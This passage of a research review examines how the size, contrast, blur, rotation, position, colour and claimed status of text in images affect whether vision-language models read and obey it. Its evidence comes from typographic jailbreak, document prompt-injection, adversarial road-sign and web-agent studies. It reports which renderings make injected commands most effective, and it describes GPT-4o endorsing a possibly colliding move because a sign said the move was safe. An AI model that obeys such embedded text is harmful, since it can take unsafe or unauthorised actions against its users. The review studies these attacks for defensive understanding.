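In İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, each of 300 images contains two phrases in the same place, one drawn in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. The researchers asked ten people and six models to transcribe everything they could read. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. These are the shares of phrases they transcribed exactly:

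| Image size in pixels | Phrase | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | Outlined | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
| 512 × 512 | Shaded | 96.3% | 0–1.0% |
| 64 × 64 | Outlined | 0% | 0% |
| 64 × 64 | Shaded | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

At the larger size, people read both phrases in 96% of the images. The models read almost none of the shaded phrases, even when the prompt described the two layers and explained how to separate them. But they read nearly all the shaded phrases in the small images, where the outlines had disappeared. So the shaded letters were not too faint for the models, and the sharp outlines seem to have kept the models from transcribing them at the larger size.

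Another experiment by Gavrikov and colleagues gives this some support. They combined the coarse shapes of one photograph with the fine detail of another and asked people and models what the image showed. People named the coarse picture 79.5% of the time, and no model did so more than 61% of the time. But several models named the coarse picture more often than the fine one, so a general bias toward fine detail can't be the whole explanation.

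The two-layer images use a single style of lettering, and the researchers didn't test each layer alone at full size. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with a different design in *Visible Yet Unreadable*. They printed the two halves of eight-letter words on top of each other, one in red and one in green. Ten people read all of the words, while no model, including GPT-5, read more than 20%.

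Models have much less trouble with ordinary print on a plain page. Still, an experimenter can't establish that a model could read some text by checking that people can. Resizing an image can change which text a model reads as well as make text harder to read, so a user looking at the original image and a model working from a smaller copy might read different phrases.

### Finding text without looking for it

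Wick's prompt was "Is there a red letter T in this image?", and the other search experiments also specified the target or described how it would differ. These experiments measure search conspicuity, whereas noticing an instruction that nobody has mentioned depends on attention conspicuity. The drivers near Melbourne reported far more discs when they were looking for them, and there is evidence that models also depend heavily on what they have been told to do.

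Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma 4 26B to mark the places they would examine in 4,887 scenes. When Qwen had to find an object that was in the scene, its marks had a correlation of 0.73 with the gaze of people searching for that object and 0.15 with the gaze of people memorising the scene. When it had to remember the scene, the correlations were 0.35 with the searchers' gaze and 0.48 with the memorisers'. The places a model marks in a picture therefore depend on its task, much as people's gaze does.

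The closest comparison for text comes from images in which Gavrikov and colleagues printed the name of one object across a photograph of another. When asked which option best described the image, Gemma 4 12B chose the printed word 6.6% of the time, while people chose it 32.5% of the time. When the prompt directed it to the text, the model chose the word 98.7% of the time. Under the neutral question, Gemma probably registered the word even when it answered with the object, because the researchers could recover both from its internal activity almost perfectly.

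Models differ in this way from the drivers, many of whom probably never saw the discs. Text that is "unsought" for a model may have little influence on the answer, even though the model has encoded it.

One apparent exception provides little evidence about what models notice. Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, showed models one odd object among similar ones and asked how it differed, without saying which object it was. On F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, GPT-4o scored 89.2 on artificial grids and 47.6 on photographs. When the researchers gave it the odd object's coordinates in the photographs, it scored 47.3, and when they drew a red box around the object, it scored 42.6. These hints should have helped if the problem had been finding the object. GPT-4o more likely had trouble naming the difference, or named it differently from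 the people who labelled the photographs.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) comes closer to the invoice case. Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to 12 images, most of them chest X-rays, and asked models to count the pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it 54% of the time. When Shin asked the models to describe everything, including anything unexpected, the four models tested reported the star in 79 to 96% of the images. The result resembles that of a well-known experiment in which people counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

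But the models may have detected the star and left it out because nobody had asked about it. Shin found the same pattern in typed medical cases, which contained no images. GPT-4o mentioned a second, life-threatening finding in 8% of cases when asked to assess a lung nodule, and in about 100% when asked for all significant findings. Claude Opus 4.8 usually mentioned the second finding either way, which suggests that developers can train models to report important findings without being asked.

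A model can also fail to mention something that may have influenced it. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) tested a Qwen2.5 model on questions about polygons, adding misleading text and a misleading visual mark that both pointed to the same wrong answer. The model gave that answer 49 times, and 41 of its explanations didn't mention the mark. These counts can't show whether the model missed the mark or used it without saying so. A better way to test whether text the model wasn't asked to look for has an effect is to change or remove it and see whether the answer changes.

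Colour difference, size relative to neighbours, and the number and variety of competing objects all affect how well models search, so sign research is a good source of variables to test on them. Its distances and viewing angles don't transfer, because they depend on the human eye. The search experiments don't show how much any of these variables would change a model's response to an instruction it was not looking for. Unlike a star on an X-ray, text in an image can contain a command, which might influence the model's answer even if it looks like every other line on the page.

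## How do size, contrast, blur and position change obedience?

The largest test of type size mostly measures how large text must be for models to read it. The user had asked the model to follow the image, and compliance rose steeply between 6-pixel and 10-pixel type, then levelled off. When embedded text competes with a user's question, some models obey it more often as it gets larger and darker, even well beyond 10 pixels. Other models' compliance hardly changes with size or contrast.

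### Twelve font sizes

The size test comes from the Cisco study that Balakrishnan and colleagues published in April 2026. They drew their 1,000 harmful requests, which came from the public collection SALAD-Bench, in sans-serif type on squares of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They did this at twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels, using only requests short enough to fit at the largest size. Here are the shares of requests that each model complied with:

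| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 px | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 px | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 px | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 12–28 px | 5.7–7.7% | 16.4–18.8% | 72.6–75.5% | 41.4–48.2% |

The differences between type sizes above 10 pixels are mostly noise. The study has two sets of results for plain 20-pixel type because the researchers also used that size as the baseline for their blur and rotation tests. Qwen3-VL complied with 48.2% of requests in one set and 43.4% in the other, and GPT-4o with 7.7% and 6.0%. A gap of two or three points between sizes such as 14 and 22 pixels therefore means little.

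This curve is best understood as a legibility curve. The model had no need to notice the text unprompted, and the requests were the same at every size, so a model that had read one had much the same reasons to comply or refuse. That leaves

compliance at a given size ≈ P(read at that size) × P(comply, given read)

If models read nearly all type that is 12 pixels or larger, dividing a model's rate at a smaller size by its average rate at those larger sizes gives a rough estimate of how much of the smaller type it could read. For 8-pixel type, the result is about 0.9 for Mistral and Qwen3-VL and a little under 0.6 for Claude and GPT-4o. Part of GPT-4o's difficulty probably comes from resizing. If the service scaled these square images down to 768 pixels, as OpenAI's documentation describes, 8-pixel type would have shrunk to 6 pixels.

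Once the text was readable, compliance depended far more on the content of the request than on font size. The requests came from four methods. At 20 pixels, GPT-4o complied with 38.4% of the requests from one method and none from another, while its overall compliance rate varied by only two percentage points between 10 and 28 pixels.

### Font size and letter height

Letters are smaller than their font size, which measures the box that a typeface's designer draws them in. The box also has room for accents and for the tails of letters such as "g". In common sans-serif typefaces, capitals are about 0.7 times the font size, so they are about 4 pixels tall in 6-pixel type and about 7 pixels tall in 10-pixel type. Small letters such as "x" are about half the font size. *Reading in the Dark with Foveated Event Vision* (2025) gives 2.25 millimetres for the lower-case letters of 12-point type, which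 is 0.53 of the font size.

Tests of reading alone put the limit in the same range. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) asked seven recent models to read random five-character codes, each ringed in red so that the models did not have to search for it. On images 1,024 pixels wide, each model could read half the codes once the capitals were 4 to 6 pixels tall. Models often went from few correct answers at one size to nearly all at the next, which would explain why compliance in the Cisco study jumped and then stayed flat.

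*Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) tested models' eyesight with charts like an optician's. Most models read at least 90% of the characters correctly down to a height of about 5 pixels, but GPT-4o needed characters 7.2 pixels tall. This is consistent with GPT-4o's poor results with 8-pixel type, whose capitals are less than 6 pixels tall.

These limits apply to small images. On a canvas 8,000 pixels wide, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed capitals 12.0 pixels tall, compared with 4.2 pixels on the 1,024-pixel canvas, because the service shrinks large images. Experimenters therefore need to report image size as well as font size for readers to judge whether the model could read the text.

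Sizes in points are even harder to compare. *FocusVTC* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B needed 9-point type to copy random strings with at most 5% of characters wrong. A point is 1/72 of an inch, so 9-point type is 9 pixels at 72 dots per inch and 18 at 144. Without knowing the resolution, nobody can tell whether this result agrees with the Cisco results.

### Blur, rotation and lower contrast

Balakrishnan and colleagues also altered their images with 20-pixel type, which all four models could read easily when it was clean. Here are the compliance rates:

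| Change to the image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Contrast halved | 7.6% | 14.9% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Grey background | 8.1% | 17.0% | 76.0% | 44.0% |
| Colours inverted | 5.4% | 17.4% | 74.0% | 43.5% |
| Random noise | 5.1% | 16.6% | 74.4% | 41.8% |
| Moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
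| Blur, noise and low contrast together | 3.0% | 3.2% | 44.6% | 28.7% |
| Rotated 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Rotated 90° | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |

Changes that left the letter shapes intact had little effect on obedience. Halving the contrast of black type on a white page still leaves more contrast than the models needed, so this result doesn't show that contrast is unimportant. Heavy blur reduced obedience much more. It spread each point over roughly 10 pixels, and the capitals were only about 14 pixels tall, so neighbouring strokes and letters ran together.

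The effect of rotation is more surprising, since rotation barely changes the size or sharpness of the letters. At 30°, Claude's rate fell by more than half, from 18.0% to 8.3%, although Balakrishnan and colleagues describe it as relatively stable under rotation. That is a slightly larger proportional drop than Mistral's, from 74.5% to 37.7%, but it looks small in percentage points because Claude's rate was already low. Only GPT-4o was unaffected at 30°. Models probably see far more upright text than slanted text in training, which would make rotated text harder to read. But the researchers didn't ask the models to transcribe the rotated text, so they can't tell whether Claude misread the requests or read them and refused more often.

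Photographs usually combine several of these problems. Tang and Shin had people walk backwards while filming packaging, books and other objects with text on them, which made the letters smaller and added camera shake and compression. Models began to make more errors when the average text height fell to about 20 pixels, four times the limit for clean text. A threshold measured on clean text therefore probably overstates how far away a model can read a real sign.

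### Does embedding distance predict compliance?

The Cisco team proposed a single number that might predict all of this: the distance between the encodings of the pictured text and of the same text typed. They scaled both vectors to length 1 before measuring it:

d = ‖ v_image / ‖v_image‖ − v_text / ‖v_text‖ ‖

Across the twelve font sizes, compliance tended to fall as embedding distance rose. The correlations ranged from −0.71 to −0.80 with the embedding model JinaCLIP and from −0.81 to −0.93 with another, Qwen3-VL-Embedding. The researchers concluded that embedding distance reliably predicts attack success.

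Two of the twelve sizes, 6 and 8 pixels, have both the greatest distances and the lowest compliance. A correlation can be strong because of two such points even if the other ten show no relationship. The published averages make it possible to check this by recalculating the correlation from 10 pixels up:

| Model tested | JinaCLIP, all sizes | JinaCLIP, 10 px and up | Qwen3-VL-Embedding, all sizes | Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 10 px and up |
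|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.80 | +0.21 | −0.84 | +0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.73 | +0.80 | −0.81 | +0.46 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −0.71 | −0.13 | −0.90 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −0.80 | −0.57 | −0.93 | −0.59 |

The correlation between distance and compliance disappears for GPT-4o, while a moderate negative correlation remains for Qwen3-VL. For Claude it becomes positive, at +0.80, but drops to +0.40 without one unusually high rate at 10 pixels, so Claude probably doesn't comply more as the distance grows. These values are all imprecise because they come from ten noisy data points, but they don't support using distance to predict compliance for text that a model can read.

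Distance and compliance again have strong negative correlations for the altered images, but comparing the two experiments gives evidence against the hypothesis that distance determines compliance. The average JinaCLIP distance was nearly the same for clean 8-pixel type (1.242) and heavily blurred 20-pixel type (1.244). Yet Mistral complied with 67.9% of the small requests and 26.7% of the blurred ones, and Claude with 10.5% and 0.7%.

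Embedding distance also fails to predict which requests GPT-4o will accept. The requests it always refused had the lowest average distance (1.07), while the group it accepted most often had a distance of 1.12. Embedding distance can help detect text that is too small or distorted to read, but it is little help in predicting whether a model will follow text it has read.

### When the text competes with a question

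In their 2025 tests of printed instructions that compete with the user's question, Cheng and colleagues also changed the size, opacity and position of the text for 12 open models, using 2,000 photographs. These are the success rates for five of the open models, with the apology as the target word:

| Model | 8 pt | 12 pt | 16 pt | 20 pt | 20 pt at 25% opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.3% | 78.5% | 87.0% | 90.5% | 49.0% |
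| LLaVA-1.6-72B | 2.0% | 41.5% | 61.3% | 68.8% | 24.7% |
| Ovis2-16B | 0% | 2.5% | 8.0% | 39.0% | 18.4% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 3.0% | 15.3% | 32.0% | 25.8% | 5.1% |
| Ovis2-34B | 0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 14.3% | 4.2% |

Larger and more opaque text usually had more effect. But six of the 12 models, including three of the four LLaVA models, obeyed less than 2% of the time in every rendering. Changing how the text looks can make little difference to a model that can copy out a command but practically never obeys it.

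Legibility surely explains some of the increase with size, but it explains the results for faint text less well. When Cheng and colleagues asked models to copy the instruction at 25% opacity, or almost white on a white background, most could still do it. Yet cutting the opacity to 25% nearly halved Qwen2.5-VL-72B's obedience. Models may give faint text less weight even when they can read it, or they may overlook it unless asked to look for text, as they were in the copying test.

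Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, tested newer models in a more demanding situation. The researchers, from UC Berkeley and Meta, took 100 document images and asked the model a question about each one. Text added to the document tried to make the model call a software tool, such as one for paying a bill. The system prompt said to call the tool only if the user's request required it. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the right tool with exactly the right details. The default rendering was a single black line across the top of the page. Here are some of the results when they changed one factor at a time:

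| Rendering | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| 8 px type | 7% | 5% | 76% |
| 12 px type | 12% | 34% | 71% |
| 16 px type | 24% | 43% | 82% |
| 24 px type | 32% | 39% | 70% |
| Contrast slightly lowered (shade 102) | 40% | 40% | 77% |
| Contrast lowered further (shade 178) | 0% | 13% | 82% |
| Almost the colour of the page (shade 238) | 0% | 0% | 77% |
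| In the centre | 18% | 0% | 63% |
| On the left | 1% | 14% | 36% |
| On the right | 7% | 6% | 45% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were much more likely to obey large, dark text. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed small or faint text nearly as often as the default. Its rates for fixed type sizes ranged from 65% to 88% but didn't rise steadily with size. Each figure comes from 100 tasks, so a rate of 47% has a margin of error of about 10 points. Sampling error can't explain differences as large as those between Claude's 7% and 32% or GPT-5.5's 40% and 0%.

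A less obvious problem is the wording of the embedded text. Chen and colleagues searched for an effective wording for each model and document using the default rendering, but they don't say whether they repeated the search for the other renderings. If they reused the same wordings, the default had an unfair advantage, because it had many chances to succeed and the others had only one. Any change to the image might then have lowered the rate, even one that didn't affect reading or attention.

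This makes the gap between the default and the other settings less trustworthy, but it can't account for the whole pattern. The rates at 8, 12, 16 and 24 pixels can be compared with one another whether or not the researchers repeated the search. Claude's rate rises more than fourfold over that range, and GPT-5.5's rises sharply up to 16 pixels. The same goes for the lowered contrasts, where both models fall from 40% to zero. Gemini's results also show that reused wording, if the researchers did reuse it, could still work after a large change in appearance.

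Does the rise with size mean that more prominent text has more influence, or only that the models read it better? The Cisco curve was flat above 10 pixels, whereas Claude Opus 4.7's rate kept rising to 20 pixels. But the two measures aren't equally sensitive to misreading. A model can comply with a harmful request after misreading a few letters of it. To call a tool with the exact details, it has to get every character right. If it reads each character correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it copies a 60-character call without a mistake with probability

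p⁶⁰

This is 0.94 when p is 0.999 but only 0.55 when p is 0.99. A loss of accuracy too small to notice in the Cisco study could therefore nearly halve success here. The documents may also have been larger than Cisco's squares, in which case the services would have shrunk the type further. Chen and colleagues tried several defences, including blurring the image. GPT-5.5 gained the most from blurring, so it may well depend on crisp letters.

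Failure to read the text is a less convincing explanation for the effect of contrast on Claude. If the shades are ordinary grey levels from 0 for black to 255 for white, shade 178 is a light grey that most people could read on a white page. At that shade, Claude obeyed none of the 100 instructions but Gemini obeyed 82, so at least one model could read the text. The older models in Cheng and colleagues' study could also usually copy much fainter text. However, nobody asked Claude Opus 4.7 to transcribe these images, so we can't tell whether it failed to read the faint text or read it and ignored it.

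### Colour in older tests

A 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues varied the size, opacity, colour and position of misleading labels. The two models it tested most thoroughly, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, are now mainly of historical interest. Each had to identify the object in a photograph labelled with the name of something else. Without the label, both were right 97.8% of the time.

Size affected the two models differently. Increasing the label from 9 to 15 pixels lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy from 94.8% to 62.2%, but LLaVA-1.5's only from 47.6% to 40.0%, because 9-pixel type had already misled it about half the time. Raising the opacity from 40% to 100% had a large effect on both, taking LLaVA from 86.8% to 39.6% and InstructBLIP from 88.1% to 61.6%. (The paper's text and tables disagree about the smallest and faintest labels, so those results are best left aside.)

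The researchers also tried 23 colours. LLaVA's accuracy was lowest with yellow, at 37.8%, and highest with dark orange, at 58.8%. White and black misled it more than most colours did. In a separate counting task, black letters misled both models the most. These results are consistent with an effect of contrast, since white or yellow stands out on a dark photograph and black on a pale one, while medium shades such as dark orange are closer to the brightness of many ordinary scenes. The researchers didn't measure the background behind each label, so they couldn't distinguish the effect of colour from that of contrast.

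### The best position depends on the model

Instructions worked best at the top of the page for all three models that Chen and colleagues tested. Moving the text to the left reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's obedience rate from 85% to 36%. Size and contrast barely affected that model, so poor legibility probably doesn't explain the drop. A line above the document may resemble a heading or a message about the page, while a line in the middle looks like part of the contents.

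Another, more mundane explanation is that moving the text may also have changed its size and surroundings. A sentence that fills the width of a page can't keep both its size and its shape in a side margin, so the researchers would have had to shrink it, break it into several lines or let it run over the document. In the centre, it would probably overlap other print.

The older experiments don't support any general rule about position. Cheng and colleagues tried four positions in 2025. Their default position was the most effective for LLaVA-1.6-72B, at 68.8%, compared with 35.0% for the least effective. For Ovis2-34B, the same default was the least effective, at 14.3%, compared with 38.4% for the best. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues divided each photograph into a four-by-four grid. Labels in the two middle columns reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy to between 39% and 49%, while labels in the outer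 columns left it between 54% and 63%. InstructBLIP's accuracy stayed between 63% and 71% wherever the label was.

An experiment that tests only one position can rank models in the wrong order. Ovis2-16B obeyed more often than Ovis2-34B when the instruction was in the default position (39.0% against 14.3%), but less often when it was in another position (30.1% against 36.6%).

### From a street sign to pixels

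Pixel heights are easy to control on a computer but mean little to someone planning where to put a sign or a camera. For a sign near the middle of the picture and facing the camera, the conversion is

letter height in pixels = W / (2 × tan(A / 2)) × h / d

where W is the width of the image in pixels, A is the camera's horizontal angle of view, h is the real height of the letter and d is its distance. Take a camera that produces images 1,024 pixels wide with a 60° view. The first part of the formula is 1,024 / (2 × 0.577), or about 887. A letter 15 centimetres tall at 20 metres then has a height of

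887 × 0.15 / 20 ≈ 6.7 pixels

At 10 metres, the letter is about 13 pixels tall in the camera's image. If the model needs 5 pixels, as it might with clean print, it could read the sign from about 27 metres. If it needs 20 pixels, the height at which errors began to increase in Tang and Shin's video frames, it could read the sign from only about 7 metres. Under the US rule of one inch of letter height for every 30 feet, a driver could read the sign from about 55 metres, well before a robot with this camera could, because the letter would be only 2.4 pixels tall in the image at that distance.

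The same calculation works for small print. *Reading in the Dark with Foveated Event Vision* considers smart glasses with about 26 pixels per degree of view. At 50 centimetres, a wearer could comfortably read 12-point type, but its lower-case letters would be only 6.7 pixels tall. Two text-recognition programs began to make many more errors below about that height.

A higher-resolution camera helps only if the model receives the extra pixels. In a photo 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high with the same 60° view, the 15-centimetre letter would be 26 pixels tall at 20 metres. According to the resizing rules in Vohra and Xu, GPT-6.1 Sol would receive this photo at full size by default. Claude 4.7 and later models would receive a copy 2,212 pixels wide, with the letter about 14 pixels tall. Earlier Claude models would receive a copy 1,270 pixels wide, with the letter about 8 pixels tall.

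## Does standing out matter once the text is readable?

Standing out matters when a web agent is free to choose among several items. Many agents click an item more often if it has a coloured background or takes up more of the page. There is weaker evidence that standing out makes models more likely to follow embedded commands. A text's content or apparent source often affects a model more than its styling does, and most effects of appearance on obedience could have a cause other than prominence.

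### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that appearance matters only until the model can read the text. The Cisco results fit this, since compliance rose with type size and then levelled off. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also fits, reporting that signs in simulated scenes worked at a range of sizes but became much less effective once the text was too small to recognise.

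A second possibility is that prominent text influences a model more than inconspicuous text does, even when the model can read both perfectly.

The remaining explanation is that whether a model follows the text depends on what the text says and what it seems to be, such as an official sign, a system message or a stranger's note. Appearance can still matter, but only by changing what the text seems to be. For example, white letters on a red octagon look like a stop sign, and a line above a document may look like its heading.

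The explanations predict different results for the same change to an image:

| Change | Legibility alone | Salience | Content and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge text that the model already reads without error | No effect | More obedience | No effect, unless the text now looks like a heading or notice |
| Put a bright panel behind equally clear letters | No effect | More obedience, especially in dull surroundings | Depends on what the colour suggests |
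| Add similar coloured objects elsewhere in the image | No effect | Less obedience | No effect |
| Attribute the text to an authority, in the same type | No effect | No effect | More obedience |

Salience most plausibly affects whether a model notices text, but it could also give the text more influence after the model has read it. Enlarging a line makes it easier to read, more prominent and more like a heading, so the most informative experiments change one of these and hold the others fixed.

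### One card, four headings

*GradeTrap* (Dessai, 2026) varied the status of text in an image while barely changing how it looked. Each image showed a question about a practical trade-off with two defensible answers. Dessai first asked each model the question five times with no answer in the image, and kept the question if the model gave the same answer at least four times. The next images showed that answer as a student's response, with the opposite answer on a card beside it. The card's position and styling stayed the same, and only its heading changed.

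The prompt told the models to solve the problem independently and ignore all such annotations, including any official answer key. Here is how often they gave the card's answer anyway, in tests from August 2026 on the 45 questions that all three models had answered consistently:

| Card heading | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative answer | 4.4% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
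| Peer review | 2.2% | 5.2% | 14.1% |
| Teacher review | 16.3% | 5.2% | 15.6% |
| Official answer key | 31.1% | 8.9% | 34.8% |

Calling the card an official key instead of an alternative answer added 19.5 percentage points on average (95% interval 13.6 to 25.7). Changing a few words in a heading can hardly make a card that much easier to notice or read, so the card's claimed status must explain nearly all of the increase. The effect was much smaller for GPT-5.6 Luna than for the other two models.

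The card offered an answer to an ambiguous question, though, not a command. An answer key is also normally good evidence, so the models had a reason to defer to it despite being told to ignore it. Because the prompt mentioned answer keys, the experiment can't show whether status also affects text that a model has no reason to look for.

### Wording and colour on signs

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) varied the wording and colour of signs meant to mislead drones and cars. They tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, both far behind current models, on three tasks. In the first, a drone has to make an emergency landing, and the model chooses between an empty roof and a crowded roof with the sign on it. In the second, a driving system called DriveLM decides what a car should do in traffic, for example when pedestrians are crossing. In the third, a drone tracking system called CloudTrack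 decides whether a car belongs to a particular police department.

The researchers made a list of about ten phrases for each task, and a search program then chose a phrase and its colours together. To find out how much each part contributed, they ran an *ablation*, which means removing one part of a method at a time. In one version, the program chose the colours but had to use a phrase from a rival method or, for driving, a random phrase from the list. In the other, the researchers used each phrase on the list in plain colours such as black and white. These are the success rates:

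| Task | Model | Chosen colours, other phrase | Listed phrases, plain colours | Phrase and colours chosen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 6.3% | 25.5% | 72.75% |
| Landing | InternVL2.5 | 26.0% | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| CloudTrack | GPT-4o | 0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| CloudTrack | InternVL2.5 | 40.5% | 84.9% | 92.5% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 58.3% | 66.2% | 84.2% |
| Driving | InternVL2.5 | 43.1% | 50.6% | 55.2% |

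In every row, better wording in plain colours was more effective than better colours with the rival method's phrase. In the landing task, choosing colours for the rival method's phrases gave almost the same success rates as the rival method itself (6.3% against 6.25% for GPT-4o, and 26.0% against 26.5% for InternVL2.5). Colour apparently couldn't make up for a poor phrase, though how large the effect of wording looks depends on how poor that phrase was.

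GPT-4o's landing result is the best evidence that appearance also matters. Its success rate rose from 25.5% to 72.75%, a 7.8-fold increase in the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). In the same comparison, its odds rose 2.7-fold for driving and 1.8-fold for CloudTrack. InternVL2.5 gained at most eight percentage points on any task, and its full results have margins of error of 9 to 13 points, so colour may have had no effect on it.

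The program could change only colours and wording, not the size, typeface or position of the text. Black on white already has close to the greatest possible luminance contrast, so GPT-4o's gain can't have come from making the letters contrast more with their panel. That rules out the most obvious explanation based on legibility, but three other explanations remain.

A coloured panel might stand out more from a grey roof than a white panel does, an effect called colour pop-out. Models easily find uniquely coloured objects even in crowded displays, at least when the prompt says what to look for.

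Another possible explanation is the meaning of the colours. Green often marks what is safe or permitted, so a sign in suitable colours might look more like a genuine landing marker. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by keeping the phrase the same and testing each sign colour on roofs of different colours. The best sign colour should change with the roof if pop-out is responsible, but stay the same if meaning is.

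The least interesting explanation is selection by search, and it could account for much of the gain. The plain-colour figure seems to average over the whole list of phrases, whereas the full method used the best combination of phrase and colours. Suppose that two of ten phrases worked 72.75% of the time in black and white, and the other eight worked 13.7% of the time. The average would be

(2 × 72.75% + 8 × 13.7%) / 10 ≈ 25.5%

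and simply picking one of the two good phrases would give the full method's result, with no contribution from colour. These phrase-by-phrase rates are invented, but the published averages are consistent with them. The chosen signs worked nearly as well on images that the program had not used, which makes luck with particular images an unlikely explanation. A good phrase would carry over to new images just as a good colour would, however.

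Burbano and colleagues show one driving scene in which the wording was the same and only the colours differed. DriveLM, running on GPT-4o, stopped for pedestrians with one colour scheme and drove on with the other. This suggests that colour can sometimes change the model's decision. But the model's answers vary between runs, so one pair of pictures can't show how often that happens.

In tests with a small robot car, GPT-4o sometimes wrote that moving forward could cause a collision and then recommended it anyway, citing the sign as evidence that it was safe. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but GPT-4o seems to have read the sign and given it too much weight. For CloudTrack, where the sign is a label saying what the car is, wording explains nearly all of the sign's success. A suitable label in plain colours already succeeded about 85% of the time with both models.

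### What makes web agents click

Web agents are VLM systems that browse websites for a user. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (January 2026), Yu, Yu and colleagues tested appearance much more broadly, with the wording held fixed. They saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR and restyled the first item in each list in 48 ways, such as giving it a coloured background, a different font or a new position. Four agents browsed each version 50 times by scrolling through screenshots and clicking on an item.

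On average, a coloured background raised the share of trials in which agents clicked the item by 11.7 percentage points. Enlarging the item's card (the box with its picture and details) also increased clicks, though a larger card also receives more badly aimed clicks. Changing the font or text colour generally had little effect. Blurring the whole card greatly reduced clicks, but blurring only its picture rarely did, so the agents evidently relied on reading the text.

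Fonts may matter little because models perceive them poorly. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) examines Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention in six examples where the model misjudged the typeface, size or style of some text. When it got the typeface wrong, its attention was spread almost evenly over the characters instead of concentrating on details such as serifs. A model could still be influenced by a font that it can't name. One of the web agents, UI-TARS 7B, was an exception to the general result, and the five versions it clicked most all had a larger or different font.

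Yu and colleagues also recorded how often each agent mentioned the item in its written reasoning. If prominence works by making an agent notice something, mentions should rise along with clicks. These are the results for the version that each agent clicked most, averaged over the websites:

| Agent | Most-clicked version | Clicks: original → restyled | Mentions: original → restyled |
|---|---|---|---|
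| OpenAI CUA | Orange background | 36.4% → 49.6% | 64.8% → 66.8% |
| UI-TARS 7B | 24-pixel type | 25.6% → 40.9% | 55.6% → 58.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Card 1.5 times as large | 32.0% → 68.0% | 55.0% → 65.2% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | Green background | 28.0% → 77.0% | 41.4% → 39.8% |

The top result out of 48 is partly luck. With about 250 trials per version, the luckiest of 48 equally attractive versions would beat the average by six or seven points. That could account for half of OpenAI CUA's increase but only a small part of GLM's or Qwen's.

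Agents tended to mention the most-clicked versions more often, so Yu and colleagues conclude that these versions generally attracted more attention. But GLM's clicks nearly tripled on the green background while its mentions stayed about the same. It clicked the green item in 77% of trials but mentioned it in only 40%, so mentions are a poor measure of what it noticed.

GLM clicked the item 77% of the time on green and 6% of the time on a vivid purple, but mentioned it in about 39% of trials with either colour. The purple is missing from the study's main list of colours and may have appeared on fewer of the websites. If the result holds up, prominence can't easily explain it, since both colours stand out on an ordinary page. The colours' meanings are a better explanation, but they would have to differ between models, because Qwen3-VL-8B clicked the item 55% of the time on a similar purple,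 one of its highest rates.

A more prominent position can also reduce clicks. Moving the item from the list into a banner at the top of the page lowered OpenAI CUA's clicks from 36% to 21% and GLM's from 28% to 12%. In a sidebar, OpenAI CUA's clicks fell to 5.5%. Banners and sidebars often contain advertisements, which people tend to ignore, and the agents may also have learned to ignore items that look like advertisements.

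In all of these choices, the agents had no strong reason to prefer one laptop or hotel, so a small influence could determine which one they picked. But a command in an image usually has to override a request from the user. The orange background multiplied OpenAI CUA's odds of clicking by about 1.7. If a background had the same effect on a command that a model obeys 1% of the time, the rate would rise only to 1.7%.

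Images can also shift free choices without any added text. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) used an image editor to make photographs of products, houses, hotels and job candidates more appealing. Nine VLMs then chose the edited versions much more often than the originals, and people also preferred them. But the edits added things like plants, warmer lighting and business clothes, so they changed what the pictures suggested as well as how much they stood out.

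### When an image contradicts expectations

*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, separates the effect of degrading something from the effect of making it more prominent, although it uses objects instead of text. It tested 11 open models on images that contradict what people would expect, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder. It measured how strongly each model preferred the answer that fits the image ("eagle") over the one that fits expectations ("parrot").

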